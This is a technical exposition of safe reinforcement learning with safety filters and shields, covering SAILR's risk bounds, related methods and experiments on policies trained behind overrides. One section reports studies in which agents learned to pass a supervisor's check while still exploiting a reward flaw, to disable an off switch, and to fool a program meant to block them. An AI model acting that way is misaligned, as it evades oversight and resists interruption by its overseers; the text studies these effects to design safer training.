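$$\bar V^{\pi'} \;\le\; \bar Q(d_0,\mu)+\frac{\min\{\sigma+\eta,\,2\gamma\}}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $d_0$ is the distribution of starting states, and $\bar Q(d_0,\mu)$ is the estimated risk of the backup policy averaged over them. The proof uses the performance difference lemma, which goes back to work by Sham Kakade and John Langford in 2002. For any bounded function $f$ of the state,

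$$\bar V^{\pi'}-f(d_0)=\mathbb E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Big(c(s_t,a_t)+\gamma f(s_{t+1})-f(s_t)\Big)\right]$$

This holds because each term $\gamma^{t+1}f(s_{t+1})$ is added at step $t$ and subtracted at step $t+1$, which leaves only $-f(s_0)$ and the discounted cost.

Let $f(s)$ be $\bar Q(s,\mu)$ in safe states. The unsafe set has two states. Let $f$ be 1 in the first, where the agent spends one step, and 0 in the second, where it stays. The bracket is then $1+0-1=0$ in the first unsafe state and 0 in the second, so only safe states contribute to the sum.

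In a safe state the cost is 0, and admissibility limits the bracket to $\sigma+\bar Q(s,a)-\bar Q(s,\mu)$, which is $\sigma$ plus the advantage. An action that the rule lets through has an advantage of at most $\eta$. A replacement action from the backup policy has an average advantage of exactly 0, by definition. The bracket is therefore at most $\sigma+\eta$ on average. Neither number needs to count for more than $\gamma$, because $\bar Q$ never exceeds $\gamma$ in a safe state, so the limit per safe step is

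$$x=\min\{\sigma,\gamma\}+\min\{\eta,\gamma\}$$

It remains to count the safe steps, with their discount weights. An episode without an accident has a total weight of $1/(1-\gamma)$, and an accident at step $t$ removes $\gamma^t/(1-\gamma)$ of it. The average is thus $(1-\bar V^{\pi'})/(1-\gamma)$, which gives

$$\bar V^{\pi'}-\bar Q(d_0,\mu)\;\le\;\frac{x}{1-\gamma}\left(1-\bar V^{\pi'}\right)$$

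The proof that Wagener and colleagues printed has $\bar V^{\pi'}$ in place of $1-\bar V^{\pi'}$ at this point. This is evidently a slip, since their next line follows only from the corrected version:

$$\bar V^{\pi'}\;\le\;\frac{(1-\gamma)\,\bar Q(d_0,\mu)+x}{1-\gamma+x}$$

Dropping $x$ from the denominator gives the bound in the theorem, which can exceed 1. The version that keeps $x$ is tighter and never exceeds 1, because it is a weighted average of $\bar Q(d_0,\mu)$ and 1.

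The proof does not depend on what the learner proposes, so the bound holds from the first episode, when the learner's policy may be little better than random. A bound of 0.01 still allows about 100 accidents in 10,000 training episodes, and more if they happen late.

The bound depends on the backup policy's risk only at the starting states. With exact risks and $\eta = 0$, the bound is the risk of running the backup policy from the start. Braking cannot save a robot that is 0.3 from the line and moving towards it at speed 1, but a robot that starts at rest in the middle and follows the shielded policy never reaches that state.

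On a slippery floor the robot might end up there by bad luck, but the backup policy's risk at the start already includes that chance. The rule keeps the backup policy's discounted risk from rising on average from one step to the next. If that risk is 0.01 at the start, the probability that the robot is in a state with a risk of at least 0.9 at step 50 is at most $0.01/(0.9\times0.99^{50})$, or about 1.8%. This bound assumes that episodes start where the designer expected, so it no longer applies if someone puts the robot down next to the line.

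### What a threshold buys

In the two-route example, let "slow" be the backup policy, with $\gamma = 0.9$ as before. It has no risk, so the advantage of "fast" is its full discounted risk of 0.045. With $\eta = 0$, the rule blocks "fast". With $\eta = 0.045$ it permits it, since the advantage does not exceed the threshold. The risk estimates are exact, so $\sigma$ is 0, and the two bounds at $\eta = 0.045$ are

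$$\frac{0.045}{0.1}=0.45 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.045}{0.1+0.045}\approx 0.31$$

A learner that always chooses "fast" has a true risk of 0.045, a tenth of the bound in the theorem. The bounds are much higher because they allow for the learner adding a risk of $\eta$ at every step, while this robot makes the choice only once. If it returned to the fork after every safe step and chose "fast" each time, its discounted risk would be exactly $0.045/0.145$, or about 0.31. The tighter bound therefore cannot be improved without further knowledge of the task.

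To guarantee a risk of at most $\delta$ from the bound in the theorem, the designer needs

$$\eta\;\le\;(1-\gamma)\left(\delta-\bar Q(d_0,\mu)\right)-\sigma$$

In the two-route example, this means a threshold of 0.002 for the requirement $\bar V\le 0.02$, which blocks "fast" entirely. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the permitted thresholds are even smaller. The following table assumes exact estimates and a backup policy with no risk from the start.

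| Threshold $\eta$ | Bound in the theorem | Tighter bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.091 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.08 | 8 | 0.89 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 0.95 |

Wagener and colleagues set the threshold $\eta$ to 0 when they had a model of the point robot, to 0.08 when they used neural networks, and to 0.2 for the half-cheetah with the planner. The comparison with the table is rough, because they computed $\bar Q$ from the gradual cost, which can total more than 1 in an episode. Still, thresholds of 0.08 and 0.2 are far too high for the theorem to guarantee anything useful. In training, the half-cheetah had orders of magnitude fewer violations than with the constrained methods they tested for comparison. This is good experimental evidence for the rule, but the theorem does not explain the result.

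### Capping the total risk instead

Many related methods compare the estimated risk with a threshold without subtracting the risk of a backup policy. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) trains one policy to earn reward and another, the recovery policy, to reduce risk. A learned function called a safety critic estimates the discounted probability of an accident after a proposed action. If the estimate exceeds a fixed threshold, the recovery policy acts instead.

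The designer needs recorded examples of accidents, from which the critic and the recovery policy learn before training begins, but does not need a ready-made backup policy or a model. In a simulated task where a robot arm had to pull out one block without toppling the others, the method did much worse without this preparation and worked well with 1,000 recorded steps. Across six simulated tasks, its ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method, and on a physical surgical robot it was 3 times as high. The physical test had only three runs per method, and Thananjeyan and colleagues leave formal guarantees to future work.

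Other papers keep the rule but train the critic first. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a set of methods for autonomous driving, adds a warm-up stage in which the critic learns but does not yet trigger overrides. *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trains the critic fully before it trains the recovery policy. It also describes an "adversarial phenomenon" at the border of the recovery zone, which presumably arises because the two policies push the agent back and forth across that border.

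Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, do without a backup policy altogether. They train the critic to overestimate risk. If an action's estimate is above the threshold, the agent draws another action from its own policy, up to 100 times. If none passes, it takes the least risky one. The threshold changes during training:

$$\theta=(1-\gamma)\left(\delta-\hat V\right)$$

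where $\hat V$ is the average number of failures per episode in the previous round. The formula has the same form as the limit on $\eta$ above, since both spread the remaining tolerance over about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and the tolerance of 0.03 used in the experiments, a round without failures gives a threshold of 0.0003. After a round with failures in more than 3% of episodes, the threshold is negative, so no estimated probability can pass and the agent always takes the least risky action it has drawn.

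Wagener and colleagues object that limits on total risk can be too conservative where the backup policy cannot help. Suppose the point robot is at 2.2 and moving towards the line at speed 1. It crosses the line at step 4 if it brakes now, for a risk of 0.96, and at step 3 if it pushes once more before braking, for a risk of 0.97. Any limit on total risk below 0.96 blocks every action, although the override cannot prevent the accident. The advantage of the push is about 0.01, so a rule with $\eta$ slightly above that leaves the learner in control.

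This matters when the learner could find an escape that isn't part of the backup policy, such as swerving around an obstacle when it is too late to brake. Suppose the swerve takes two steps. Braking would still fail after the first step, so the estimated risk of starting to swerve is as high as the risk of braking immediately. A limit on total risk blocks the swerve, while the advantage rule allows it because swerving adds no estimated risk compared with braking.

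The difference is larger on rough ground, where even the best available backup policy might fail in 10% of episodes. If no action lowers the estimate much, a limit of 5% keeps the learner from ever acting. The advantage rule leaves the learner at least one permitted action in every state, and the guarantee for deployment also depends on this property. The method of Bharadhwaj and colleagues avoids the deadlock differently, because the agent always ends up taking one of the actions it has drawn.

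In practice, agents sometimes reach states in which an override comes too late. Thananjeyan and colleagues found that in most of their tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened. They consider this encouraging because the critic had detected the danger, so the system could have called a human at that point.

Limits on total risk also have advantages. The advantage rule measures each step against the risk in the current state, so risk can build up. If every step along an icy ledge raises the backup policy's risk by 0.05, a rule with $\eta = 0.05$ permits each step, and after ten steps the risk is about 0.5. A limit of 0.05 on total risk would stop the robot after the first step. Setting $\eta$ to 0 also prevents the build-up, and some later methods track the risk or cost already incurred in the episode. A limit on total risk is also more robust to a pessimistic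 critic. In the doorway example, the advantage rule allowed the dangerous dash because the critic estimated the backup policy's risk at 0.3, but any limit on total risk below 0.3 would have blocked it.

Unlike SAILR's $\bar Q$, the critic in *Recovery RL* learns the risk of the task policy and the recovery policy acting together, so it includes the risks that the learner will take later. This is closer to what the designer wants to limit, but the estimate has to change whenever the learner does. Because $\bar Q$ refers to a fixed backup policy, a designer can check it before training starts, and SAILR's guarantee can cover every policy the learner might try.

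Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove a bound that holds with high probability for each new policy during training. It is the sum of the tolerance, a sampling error and a term that grows with the size of the policy update, minus an allowance for the critic's overestimation. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the update term contains a factor of nearly 10,000, so the bound is useful only if the updates are extremely small or the critic overestimates greatly. In experiments, the method reduced failures by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, but quite a few still occurred even with a tolerance of zero. Most happened early, because the critic has to learn to recognize failures from the agent's own. After about 500 episodes, the failure rate had fallen below the tolerance.

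## What a policy learns from being overridden

How a policy behaves without the safeguard depends on what it learned at the steps where the safeguard replaced its action. Some algorithms learn as if the replacement had not happened, while others adapt to it. In most of the tests with the safeguard off, policies trained with one had more accidents than policies trained without one.

### What the training data leave out

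When the intervention rule replaces the point robot's push with braking, a learning algorithm can record either action for that step. If it records the push that the learner proposed, its data contain a push after which the robot stopped inside the line. If it records the braking that was executed, it gains another example of braking and learns nothing about the push. Either way, the data don't include the line crossing that the push would have caused.

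When a filter overrides the policy's chosen action, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends storing the action that was executed, because otherwise the algorithm attributes outcomes to actions that were never taken. It adds that the policy may still come to rely on the filter.

Much of this literature calls the safeguard a shield. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) distinguishes pre-shields, which remove unsafe actions before the agent chooses, from post-shields, which replace an unsafe choice. Post-shields work with any learning algorithm, but the corrections may bias what the agent learns. Under a pre-shield, the agent never tries the unsafe action or sees its bad outcome, so it can rate that action as highly as a safe one.

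### How different algorithms respond to an override

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) adds to the Markov decision process the probability $P_A(a\mid\pi,s)$ that action $a$ takes place in state $s$ when the learner's policy is $\pi$. With an intervention rule, this probability is the shielded policy. The definition also covers a worn motor that sometimes fails to carry out a command, or a supervisor who inspects the whole policy before allowing an action. The standard definitions of the best policy all agree in an ordinary decision process, but they can lead to different policies once something modifies the actions.

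Reward maximisation selects the policy that earns the most with the overrides in place. Evolution strategies do this by trying variations of a policy and favouring those that earn more, and they adapt fully to the override. In the two-route example, suppose the safeguard replaces every "fast" with "slow". All policies then earn 4.5, so nothing in training discourages a policy from proposing "fast" every time. Without the safeguard, that policy has an accident on 5% of its trips.

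Q-learning instead estimates $Q(s,a)$, the discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. It aims to satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'\mid s,a}\left[\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right]$$

The equation doesn't contain $P_A$, so its solution is the same with or without the override. Q-learning therefore learns the same values either way, provided that it stores the executed actions. In the two-route example, "fast" has a value of 8.55 and "slow" has a value of 4.5, so the policy keeps proposing "fast" however often the safeguard replaces it. When the safeguard is removed, the policy still makes the same proposals, but now they are executed.

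Ignoring the override thus makes a policy optimal for reward, but not necessarily safe. The designer could subtract a penalty from the reward for each accident. In this example, a penalty above 90 would make "slow" the better choice, since $8.55-0.045\times 90=4.5$. But Q-learning can learn about the penalty only from accidents that happen. The convergence proof of Langlois and Everitt requires the agent to execute every action in every state infinitely often, and they note that the usual random exploration does not ensure this when something modifies the actions. A safeguard that blocks every dangerous action violates this condition. The estimate for a blocked action then stays at its starting value or, with a neural network, depends on how the network extrapolates from other situations.

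Sarsa, another standard algorithm, replaces the maximum in the equation with the value of one particular next action. Langlois and Everitt consider two versions. Virtual Sarsa uses the action that the learner's policy would choose next, and it ends up ignoring the override, as Q-learning does. Empirical Sarsa uses the next action that was actually executed, so it accounts for later overrides but not the one at the current step.

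Suppose the robot can avoid the fork by taking a safe third route worth 5, and the agent has somehow obtained data about "fast". Q-learning values the fork at 8.55 and heads for it. Empirical Sarsa values the fork at only 4.5, because the safeguard would force "slow" there, and takes the third route. Once the safeguard is removed, the Empirical Sarsa policy still avoids the fork, even though the reason for avoiding it is gone. If it does end up there, it takes "fast". Empirical Sarsa may also fail to settle on any policy. Langlois and Everitt construct a small example in which its equations have no solution.

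They tested the four algorithms on a task with a flawed reward. The agent chooses between working in simulation and in reality, and exploiting the flaw pays more than completing the task properly: 1 instead of 0 in simulation, and 3 instead of 2 in reality. When the agent enters reality, a supervisor checks how its policy behaves in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task, for a reward of −3. In all 100 training runs, the algorithms arrived at these policies:

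| Algorithm | Where it chooses to work | Action in simulation | Action proposed in reality | Reward where it chooses to work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −3 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 3 |

None of these policies learned to do the real task properly, so any of them would actually exploit the flaw if the supervisor left. Evolution strategies found a policy that passes the check and exploits the flaw anyway. Langlois and Everitt say Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are arguably preferable despite their low reward, because their behaviour makes the flaw obvious to the supervisor. Similarly, if a policy ignores overrides, a reviewer judging it before release can see from the log of overrides what it would do alone, whereas a policy that adapts to them may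 have learned to avoid detection. Langlois and Everitt point out that this happened to Saunders and colleagues, whose agent learned to fool the program meant to block its actions.

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong had already studied the question in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), for interruptions that temporarily replace the agent's policy with a fixed one. They showed that Q-learning and a modified form of Sarsa ignore such interruptions when learning, while ordinary Sarsa does not. This is desirable in that setting because an agent that takes interruptions into account may try to prevent them. Langlois and Everitt observed this in a small grid world where a supervisor could stop the agent unless it first disabled its off switch. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies learned to disable the switch, while Q-learning did not.

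In a second grid world, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its moves then became random. Here Q-learning made the mistake of drinking because it did not account for the effect on its later actions, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies did not drink. Langlois and Everitt explain that Q-learning would also avoid the whisky if it stored the intended action instead of the executed one, since the random moves would then count as part of the environment. For many kinds of override, a designer can therefore decide whether Q-learning adapts by choosing which action it stores. SAILR also makes the override part of the environment, as an event that ends the episode with a penalty.

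### Tests with the shield switched off

Ferlez, Elnaggar and colleagues (*ShieldNN*, 2020) trained two policies in a driving simulator to follow a curved road with pedestrians standing on it, one with a filter that corrected the steering and one without. They tested each policy for 200 episodes with the filter off. The policy trained with the filter hit an obstacle in 44% of episodes, compared with 8.5% for the other. When they moved the pedestrians from their usual positions, the rates rose to 60% and 34%.

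The filter allowed only three collisions in all of training, while the policy trained without it still had an average collision rate of 47% at the end. The unfiltered policy, the safer of the two, had therefore learned from many crashes. The filtered policy had also learned something, since a third policy, trained without obstacles, collided in 99.5% of episodes.

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf et al., 2022) tested whether a penalty for blocked actions solves the problem. The agent played a two-player version of Snake, won by eating all one's apples first or making the opponent crash. At each crossing, the shield calculated the probability of a collision over the next 15 steps and blocked the risky directions. The agent, which used a form of Q-learning with a neural network, received 100 for a win and −100 for a loss. Two of the shields were "informed",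 meaning they also gave the agent −100 for every action they blocked. The strict one blocked directions with a collision risk above 1%, and the permissive one blocked those with a risk above 50%.

After training, each policy played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the strict shield:

| Training | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield, no penalty | 698 | 906 |
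| Strict shield, −100 per blocked action | 776 | 919 |
| Permissive shield, −100 per blocked action | 741 | 925 |

Without the shield, the agent trained without one won 43 fewer games, while the three agents trained with one won between 143 and 208 fewer. The penalty helped, but not enough, even though it was as large as the penalty for losing a game. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that an action which may lead to a collision several steps later is harder to learn from than the collision itself. The results cover only one policy for each kind of training, so chance may account for some of the differences between the three shielded agents. However, an agent with a more cautious reward also had fewer collisions after training without a shield than after training with one.

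A more recent experiment by Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, helps to separate the causes. They simulated three robots that had to cross an area with four obstacles. They first trained the robots behind a filter with soft actor-critic, a common algorithm that estimates the value of actions and shifts the policy towards those with high estimates. Without the filter, all robots reached their goals, but 98.3% of episodes included a collision. Gadipudi and colleagues attribute the collisions to the filter turning many different proposed actions into the same safe one, so the algorithm can overvalue the unsafe proposals.

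After a switch to implicit Q-learning, which estimates values only for actions that the robots executed, the collision rate fell to 8.0%. This suggests that overvalued proposals had caused most of the collisions. But with sixteen robots instead of three, both policies had a collision in every episode. The filter had kept the robots out of near-collisions in training, so the policies had no data from such situations.

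Gadipudi and colleagues supplied these data by generating artificial states in which robots are about to collide. They used the filter to correct a simple goal-seeking controller's actions in those states, then trained the policy to imitate the corrected actions. This requires no further driving. Combined with implicit Q-learning, the method reduced the collision rate to zero with three robots and to 7% with sixteen. The resulting policies were also tested on real drones without a filter, and in 17 of 18 flights every drone reached its goal without contact.

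They also prove a bound for robots whose actions set their velocity directly. Let $\nu$ be the amount by which an action of the policy violates the filter's constraint, $\alpha$ the constant that determines how quickly the filter lets robots approach each other, and $\rho$ the extra distance that it keeps. For each obstacle, wall or pair of robots,

$$\Pr(\text{collision at step }t)\;\le\;\frac{C\,\mathbb E[\nu^2]}{(\alpha\rho)^2}$$

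The average is over the states used for imitation. $C$ limits how much more often the deployed robots visit any region than it appears among these states. Multiplying the per-step bound by $T$ bounds the risk over $T$ steps. If $C$ is 4 and the typical violation is 5% of $\alpha\rho$, the bound is 1% per step and reaches 100% after 100 steps, so a useful guarantee for a long episode requires very close imitation. The robots in the experiments above control their acceleration instead. For these robots, Gadipudi and colleagues rely on measurements, because an additional error term can use up most of the safety distance.

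### Penalties, gradual removal and permanent safeguards

Overrides are penalised because a policy that the safeguard never overrides behaves the same with and without it. In theory, if the backup policy is deterministic and the learner can imitate it, even a tiny penalty ensures that the best policy never triggers an override. Any policy that does trigger one could instead propose the backup action itself, with the same result and no penalty. The Snake results show that a policy trained for a limited time can remain far from this ideal.

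Yang and colleagues combine their filter with a reward for satisfying its constraint and a penalty for relying on the filter. A humanoid robot trained this way avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter. Gadipudi and colleagues applied the same approach to their own task, where it worked well for a single robot, with collisions in at most 4% of episodes. With three robots and four obstacles, it reduced the collision rate from 98.3% to 44%, but only 11.4% of the robots reached their goals. The added reward discourages robots from approaching anything, and every route through a crowded crossing passes close to something. This is a hard test for the method, which was designed for single robots.

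Another approach is to remove the safeguard gradually while learning continues. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, tried this in six grid worlds where the agent could observe only part of its situation. After 1,000 episodes with a shield, they either switched it off at once or applied it at each step with a probability that fell slowly from 1 to 0. At the steps without the shield, an unsafe action took effect and the agent received the negative reward for it. The numbers of violations, averaged over the six tasks, were:

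| Shield | During learning (5,000 episodes) | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| Never on | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Switched off at once | 1,867 | 502 |
| Removed gradually | 27 | 5 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |

Here, unlike in Snake, even the agents that lost their shield abruptly ended up safer than those that never had one. One likely reason is that they kept learning after the shield was removed, whereas Könighofer and colleagues tested fixed policies. Another is that rewards were rare in these tasks. In one task, an agent acting at random reached the goal about 1% of the time without a shield and 8% with one, so the shield gave the agent more successes to learn from.

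Some accidents still happen during training when the shield is removed gradually. Carr and colleagues recommend removing it when it is overly cautious and when entering a forbidden state is unfortunate but not critical for safety. On a physical robot, 27 crashes may be too many. The final policies were not completely safe either, with five violations after learning.

Könighofer and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay on. With the shield on, the training method made almost no difference in their tests, and all four policies won between 906 and 925 games. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) treats the policy's reliance on the filter as an advantage. Robots playing a competitive game train and compete with the same filter, and learn to "cooperate with the filter" by choosing tactics that rarely trigger it. The long-run guarantee in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under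 Safety Filtering* does not require the policy to have any information about the filter during training.

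## Training a policy that stays safe once the intervention is removed

SAILR ends a training episode and penalizes the policy the first time a safeguard overrides it. Wagener and colleagues prove a bound showing that a policy with close to the best possible score under these rules is almost as safe without the safeguard as with it. But the bound is useful only if the score is extremely close to the best possible, and in most of their experimental settings the bound exceeds 1 however well the policy does.

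### Ending the episode at the first override

SAILR trains the policy on a surrogate problem, which differs from the real one only at the actions in the intervention set $\mathcal I$. If the learner proposes one of these actions, it receives a penalty $\tilde R<0$ and moves to an extra state $s_\dagger$, where it stays and earns nothing more. The reward in the surrogate problem is

$$\tilde r(s,a)=\begin{cases}\tilde R & \text{if } (s,a)\in\mathcal I\\ 0 & \text{if } s=s_\dagger\\ r(s,a) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

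The surrogate problem has no constraint, so any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can be used on it. In each round, the algorithm supplies a policy, and the robot runs the shielded version of that policy in the real environment. SAILR then rewrites the recorded episode before the algorithm learns from it. Suppose the point robot takes 40 ordinary steps and then proposes a push that the rule overrides. The robot brakes, but the rewritten episode contains the 40 steps, the proposed push and a penalty, and then ends. The surrogate problem would have produced the same episode, because both problems have the same transition probabilities up to the first override. The training data exclude what the backup policy does after the override, but the designer can use those steps to improve the risk estimates.

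The rewritten data include a bad outcome for the blocked action, which ordinary shielded training leaves out. In the two-route example with $\eta=0$ and $\tilde R=-1$, "fast" is worth −1 in the surrogate problem and "slow" 4.5, although "fast" is worth 8.55 in reality. Even Q-learning, which otherwise ignores overrides, would learn to choose "slow" from these data.

After an accident, the robot receives no further reward but no separate penalty either, so an override reduces its total reward more than an accident at the same step would. The scheme therefore depends on the rule detecting dangerous actions early.

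Later methods also penalize danger before it causes harm. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, 2023) combines an unconstrained algorithm with a measure of uncertainty about what is safe, and penalizes risky exploration before a violation.

### An earlier method that counts interventions

The closest predecessor of SAILR is CISR, by Turchetta and colleagues. In CISR, an automatic teacher watches a student learn. Each kind of intervention has a set of trigger states, and when the student enters one, the teacher moves it to a safe state and the episode continues. The student's policy must average at most $\kappa_i$ visits to unsafe states and at most $\tau_i$ visits to trigger states per episode. These limits take the place of a fixed penalty.

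Suppose the original problem allows $\kappa$ visits to unsafe states on average. If $\tau_i+\kappa_i\le\kappa$, then every policy that stays within the limits $\tau_i$ and $\kappa_i$ under the teacher also stays within $\kappa$ without it. The proof uses the fact that the student behaves identically with and without the teacher until it first enters a trigger state. SAILR's proof uses the same fact.

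The limits turn the student's task into a constrained problem. Turchetta and colleagues solve it by alternately training the student on its reward minus a penalty for each visit and raising the penalty if the student exceeds a limit. SAILR fixes the penalty in advance.

They tested CISR on Lunar Lander, a simulated game in which a spacecraft has to land on a pad. The teacher could use a narrow or a wide safety zone around the approach to the pad, or a sequence of both that it had optimised on earlier students. Each row gives the average for ten students:

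| Teacher during training | Failures in training | Failure rate without teacher | Success rate without teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,228.8 | 7.9% | 90.1% |
| Narrow zone only | 1.0 | 30.0% | 72.4% |
| Wide zone only | 3.4 | 17.6% | 81.4% |
| Optimised sequence | 1.6 | 10.5% | 88.4% |

The optimised sequence removed almost all failures in training, but slightly more failures occurred afterwards than with no teacher. The theorem doesn't rule this out, since it covers only policies that stay within the limits, and a solver with finite training may not find one.

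A second experiment, in Frozen Lake, bears directly on SAILR. The student crosses a slippery grid with holes in the ice. A strict teacher sent it back to the start whenever it came within one square of a hole. Students trained only with this teacher never reached the goal afterwards, because they had explored too little. Two milder teachers moved the student back to where it had been one step earlier, and their students succeeded in 85.0% and 82.7% of episodes. Students without a teacher succeeded in 76.8%, after more than 3,000 failures in training. Students that started with a mild teacher and then switched to the strict one did best, succeeding in 96.0% of episodes with no training failures.

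SAILR resembles the strict teacher because every override ends the episode. A rule that intervenes often could therefore keep the learner from ever finding a good policy. It is unclear how often this happens in practice, since Wagener and colleagues did not include CISR in their experiments.

### From the shielded policy's risk to the learner's own

Without the safeguard, the learner's policy $\pi$ can have an accident after an action that the rule would have blocked, or after a series of actions that the rule would have allowed. The intervention probability covers the blocked actions:

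$$P_{\mathcal G}(\pi)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(T=t\mid\pi)$$

Here $T$ is the step at which $\pi$ first chooses a blocked action, so each episode counts at most once. Lemma 12 in the paper states that

$$\bar V^{\pi}\;\le\;\bar V^{\pi'}+P_{\mathcal G}(\pi)$$

where $\pi'$ is the shielded policy.

To prove this, we consider accidents in the first $h$ steps of an episode in which $\pi$ runs alone. The probability that an accident happens and $\pi$ chooses at least one blocked action in those steps is at most the probability that $\pi$ chooses at least one blocked action in them.

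If it did not, the rule would have let every action through. In each state, the shielded policy takes a permitted action at least as often as $\pi$ does, because it adds the backup policy's choices to those of $\pi$:

$$\pi'(a\mid s)=\pi(a\mid s)+\mu(a\mid s)\,w(s)\;\ge\;\pi(a\mid s)$$

The probability of an episode is the product of these action probabilities and the transition probabilities, which are the same for both policies. Every accident of this kind is therefore at least as likely under $\pi'$ as under $\pi$. Adding the two groups gives

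$$\Pr(\text{accident within } h\mid\pi)\;\le\;\Pr(\text{accident within } h\mid\pi')+\Pr(\text{blocked action within } h\mid\pi)$$

and averaging over $h$ with the usual discount weights gives the lemma. The inequality for a single $h$ contains no discounting, so it also applies to a mission of, say, 1,000 steps. All the quantities on its right side are ones that a designer can estimate with the safeguard on, which makes the lemma useful for testing a policy before release.

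The lemma counts every blocked action as an accident. In the two-route example, a learner that chooses "fast" 1% of the time has an intervention probability of 0.01. Only one fast trip in twenty ends in an accident, so the learner's true discounted risk is 0.00045 and the bound is about 22 times too high. The gap is even wider if the rule intervenes long before the danger, as when a robot must stay half a metre from a wall.

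### Why a near-optimal learner rarely needs the safeguard

It remains to bound the intervention probability. Let $J$ be the average discounted reward that $\pi$ earns in the surrogate problem before any override. The value of $\pi$ there is this reward minus the expected penalty:

$$\tilde V^{\pi}=J-|\tilde R|\,P_{\mathcal G}(\pi)$$

We now change the policy so that it proposes a permitted action wherever $\pi$ would have proposed a blocked one. The changed policy never incurs the penalty, and its episodes continue where those of $\pi$ would have ended with one. It therefore takes every permitted action in every state at least as often as $\pi$ does. Since no reward is negative, it earns at least $J$, so the best value in the surrogate problem, $\tilde V^*$, is also at least $J$.

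The suboptimality $\varepsilon$ is the difference between $\tilde V^*$ and $\tilde V^{\pi}$, so

$$\varepsilon\;\ge\;J-\left(J-|\tilde R|\,P_{\mathcal G}(\pi)\right)=|\tilde R|\,P_{\mathcal G}(\pi)$$

which means that the intervention probability is at most $\varepsilon/|\tilde R|$. With $\tilde R=-1$ and the training bound for the shielded policy, this gives the theorem's bound on the learner's own risk:

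$$\bar V^{\pi}\;\le\;\bar Q(d_0,\mu)+\frac{\min\{\sigma+\eta,\,2\gamma\}}{1-\gamma}+\varepsilon$$

A policy that is exactly optimal in the surrogate problem never triggers an override if the penalty is positive, however small. With a penalty of zero, some optimal policy still avoids overrides, but others may not. For example, if the robot can get no more reward from some state, it loses nothing by triggering an override there and ending the episode.

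### States in which every action is blocked

The changed policy in this proof exists only if every state with a blocked action also has a permitted action. Wagener and colleagues call an intervention set with this property "partial" and give an example of what goes wrong without it.

An agent in state 1 can go to state 3, which is safe and gives no reward, or to state 2, for a reward of 1. The only action in state 2 leads to the unsafe set. Suppose the intervention rule blocks that action but allows the move into state 2. In the surrogate problem, going to state 3 is worth 0, while going to state 2 is worth $1+\gamma\tilde R$. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a penalty of $\tilde R=-1$, that is 0.1, so the best policy goes to state 2. Without the intervention, this policy enters the unsafe set in every episode.

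Here a penalty larger than 1.11 would solve the problem. But if the agent first walks through a long corridor to the blocked action, discounting shrinks the penalty. When the penalty comes 50 steps after the reward, it has to be larger than 194. For any fixed penalty, a long enough corridor makes the dangerous route the better one.

The advantage rule avoids this by intervening earlier. If the backup policy would go from state 1 to state 3, its risk in state 1 is zero. Moving to state 2 instead adds a discounted risk of $0.9^2=0.81$, so the rule blocks that move while the agent still has an alternative. In state 2, the only action adds no risk compared with the backup policy, so the rule allows it.

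With any threshold of at least 0, the rule permits at least one action in every state. The backup policy's estimated risk in a state is the average of $\bar Q$ over the actions it might choose there. The lowest $\bar Q$ in that state cannot exceed this average, so the action with that value has an advantage of at most 0 and is permitted. A limit on total risk doesn't guarantee a permitted action, because every action in a state may exceed the limit.

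The argument assumes that the learner has the same actions available as the backup policy. If the safeguard is an external kill switch, the designer has to check separately that the learner can always avoid triggering it. The argument also assumes that both terms of the advantage come from the same estimate $\bar Q$. The neural-network version of the point-robot experiment used separate networks for the two terms and made conservative estimates, so in some states every action might have had a positive estimated advantage. The threshold of 0.08 allows small positive advantages, but the proof no longer guarantees that every state has a permitted action.

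Methods that penalize accidents directly need a large enough penalty. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove that for any given deterministic system, some finite penalty makes the optimal policy safe, and that a larger penalty does not make the optimal policy worse. This is consistent with the corridor example because they let the penalty depend on the system. They add that the smallest sufficient penalty is often impossible to compute, and that an excessive one can hamper exploration. *ROSARL* (2023) derives a penalty for stochastic systems based on how much influence the actions have and how long an episode can take to end.

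*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) considers an agent that pays $C$ at every step after an accident. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an unsafe action leads to an accident within $H$ steps. In the worst case, the agent earns 1 at each of these steps, while a safe action earns nothing. The safe action is still better if

$$C>\frac{1}{\gamma^{H}}-1$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, the required penalty is 1.7 for an accident 100 steps ahead and 151 for one 500 steps ahead. SAILR's penalty doesn't need to grow this way, because the learner receives it while it can still choose another action.

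### How small the suboptimality has to be

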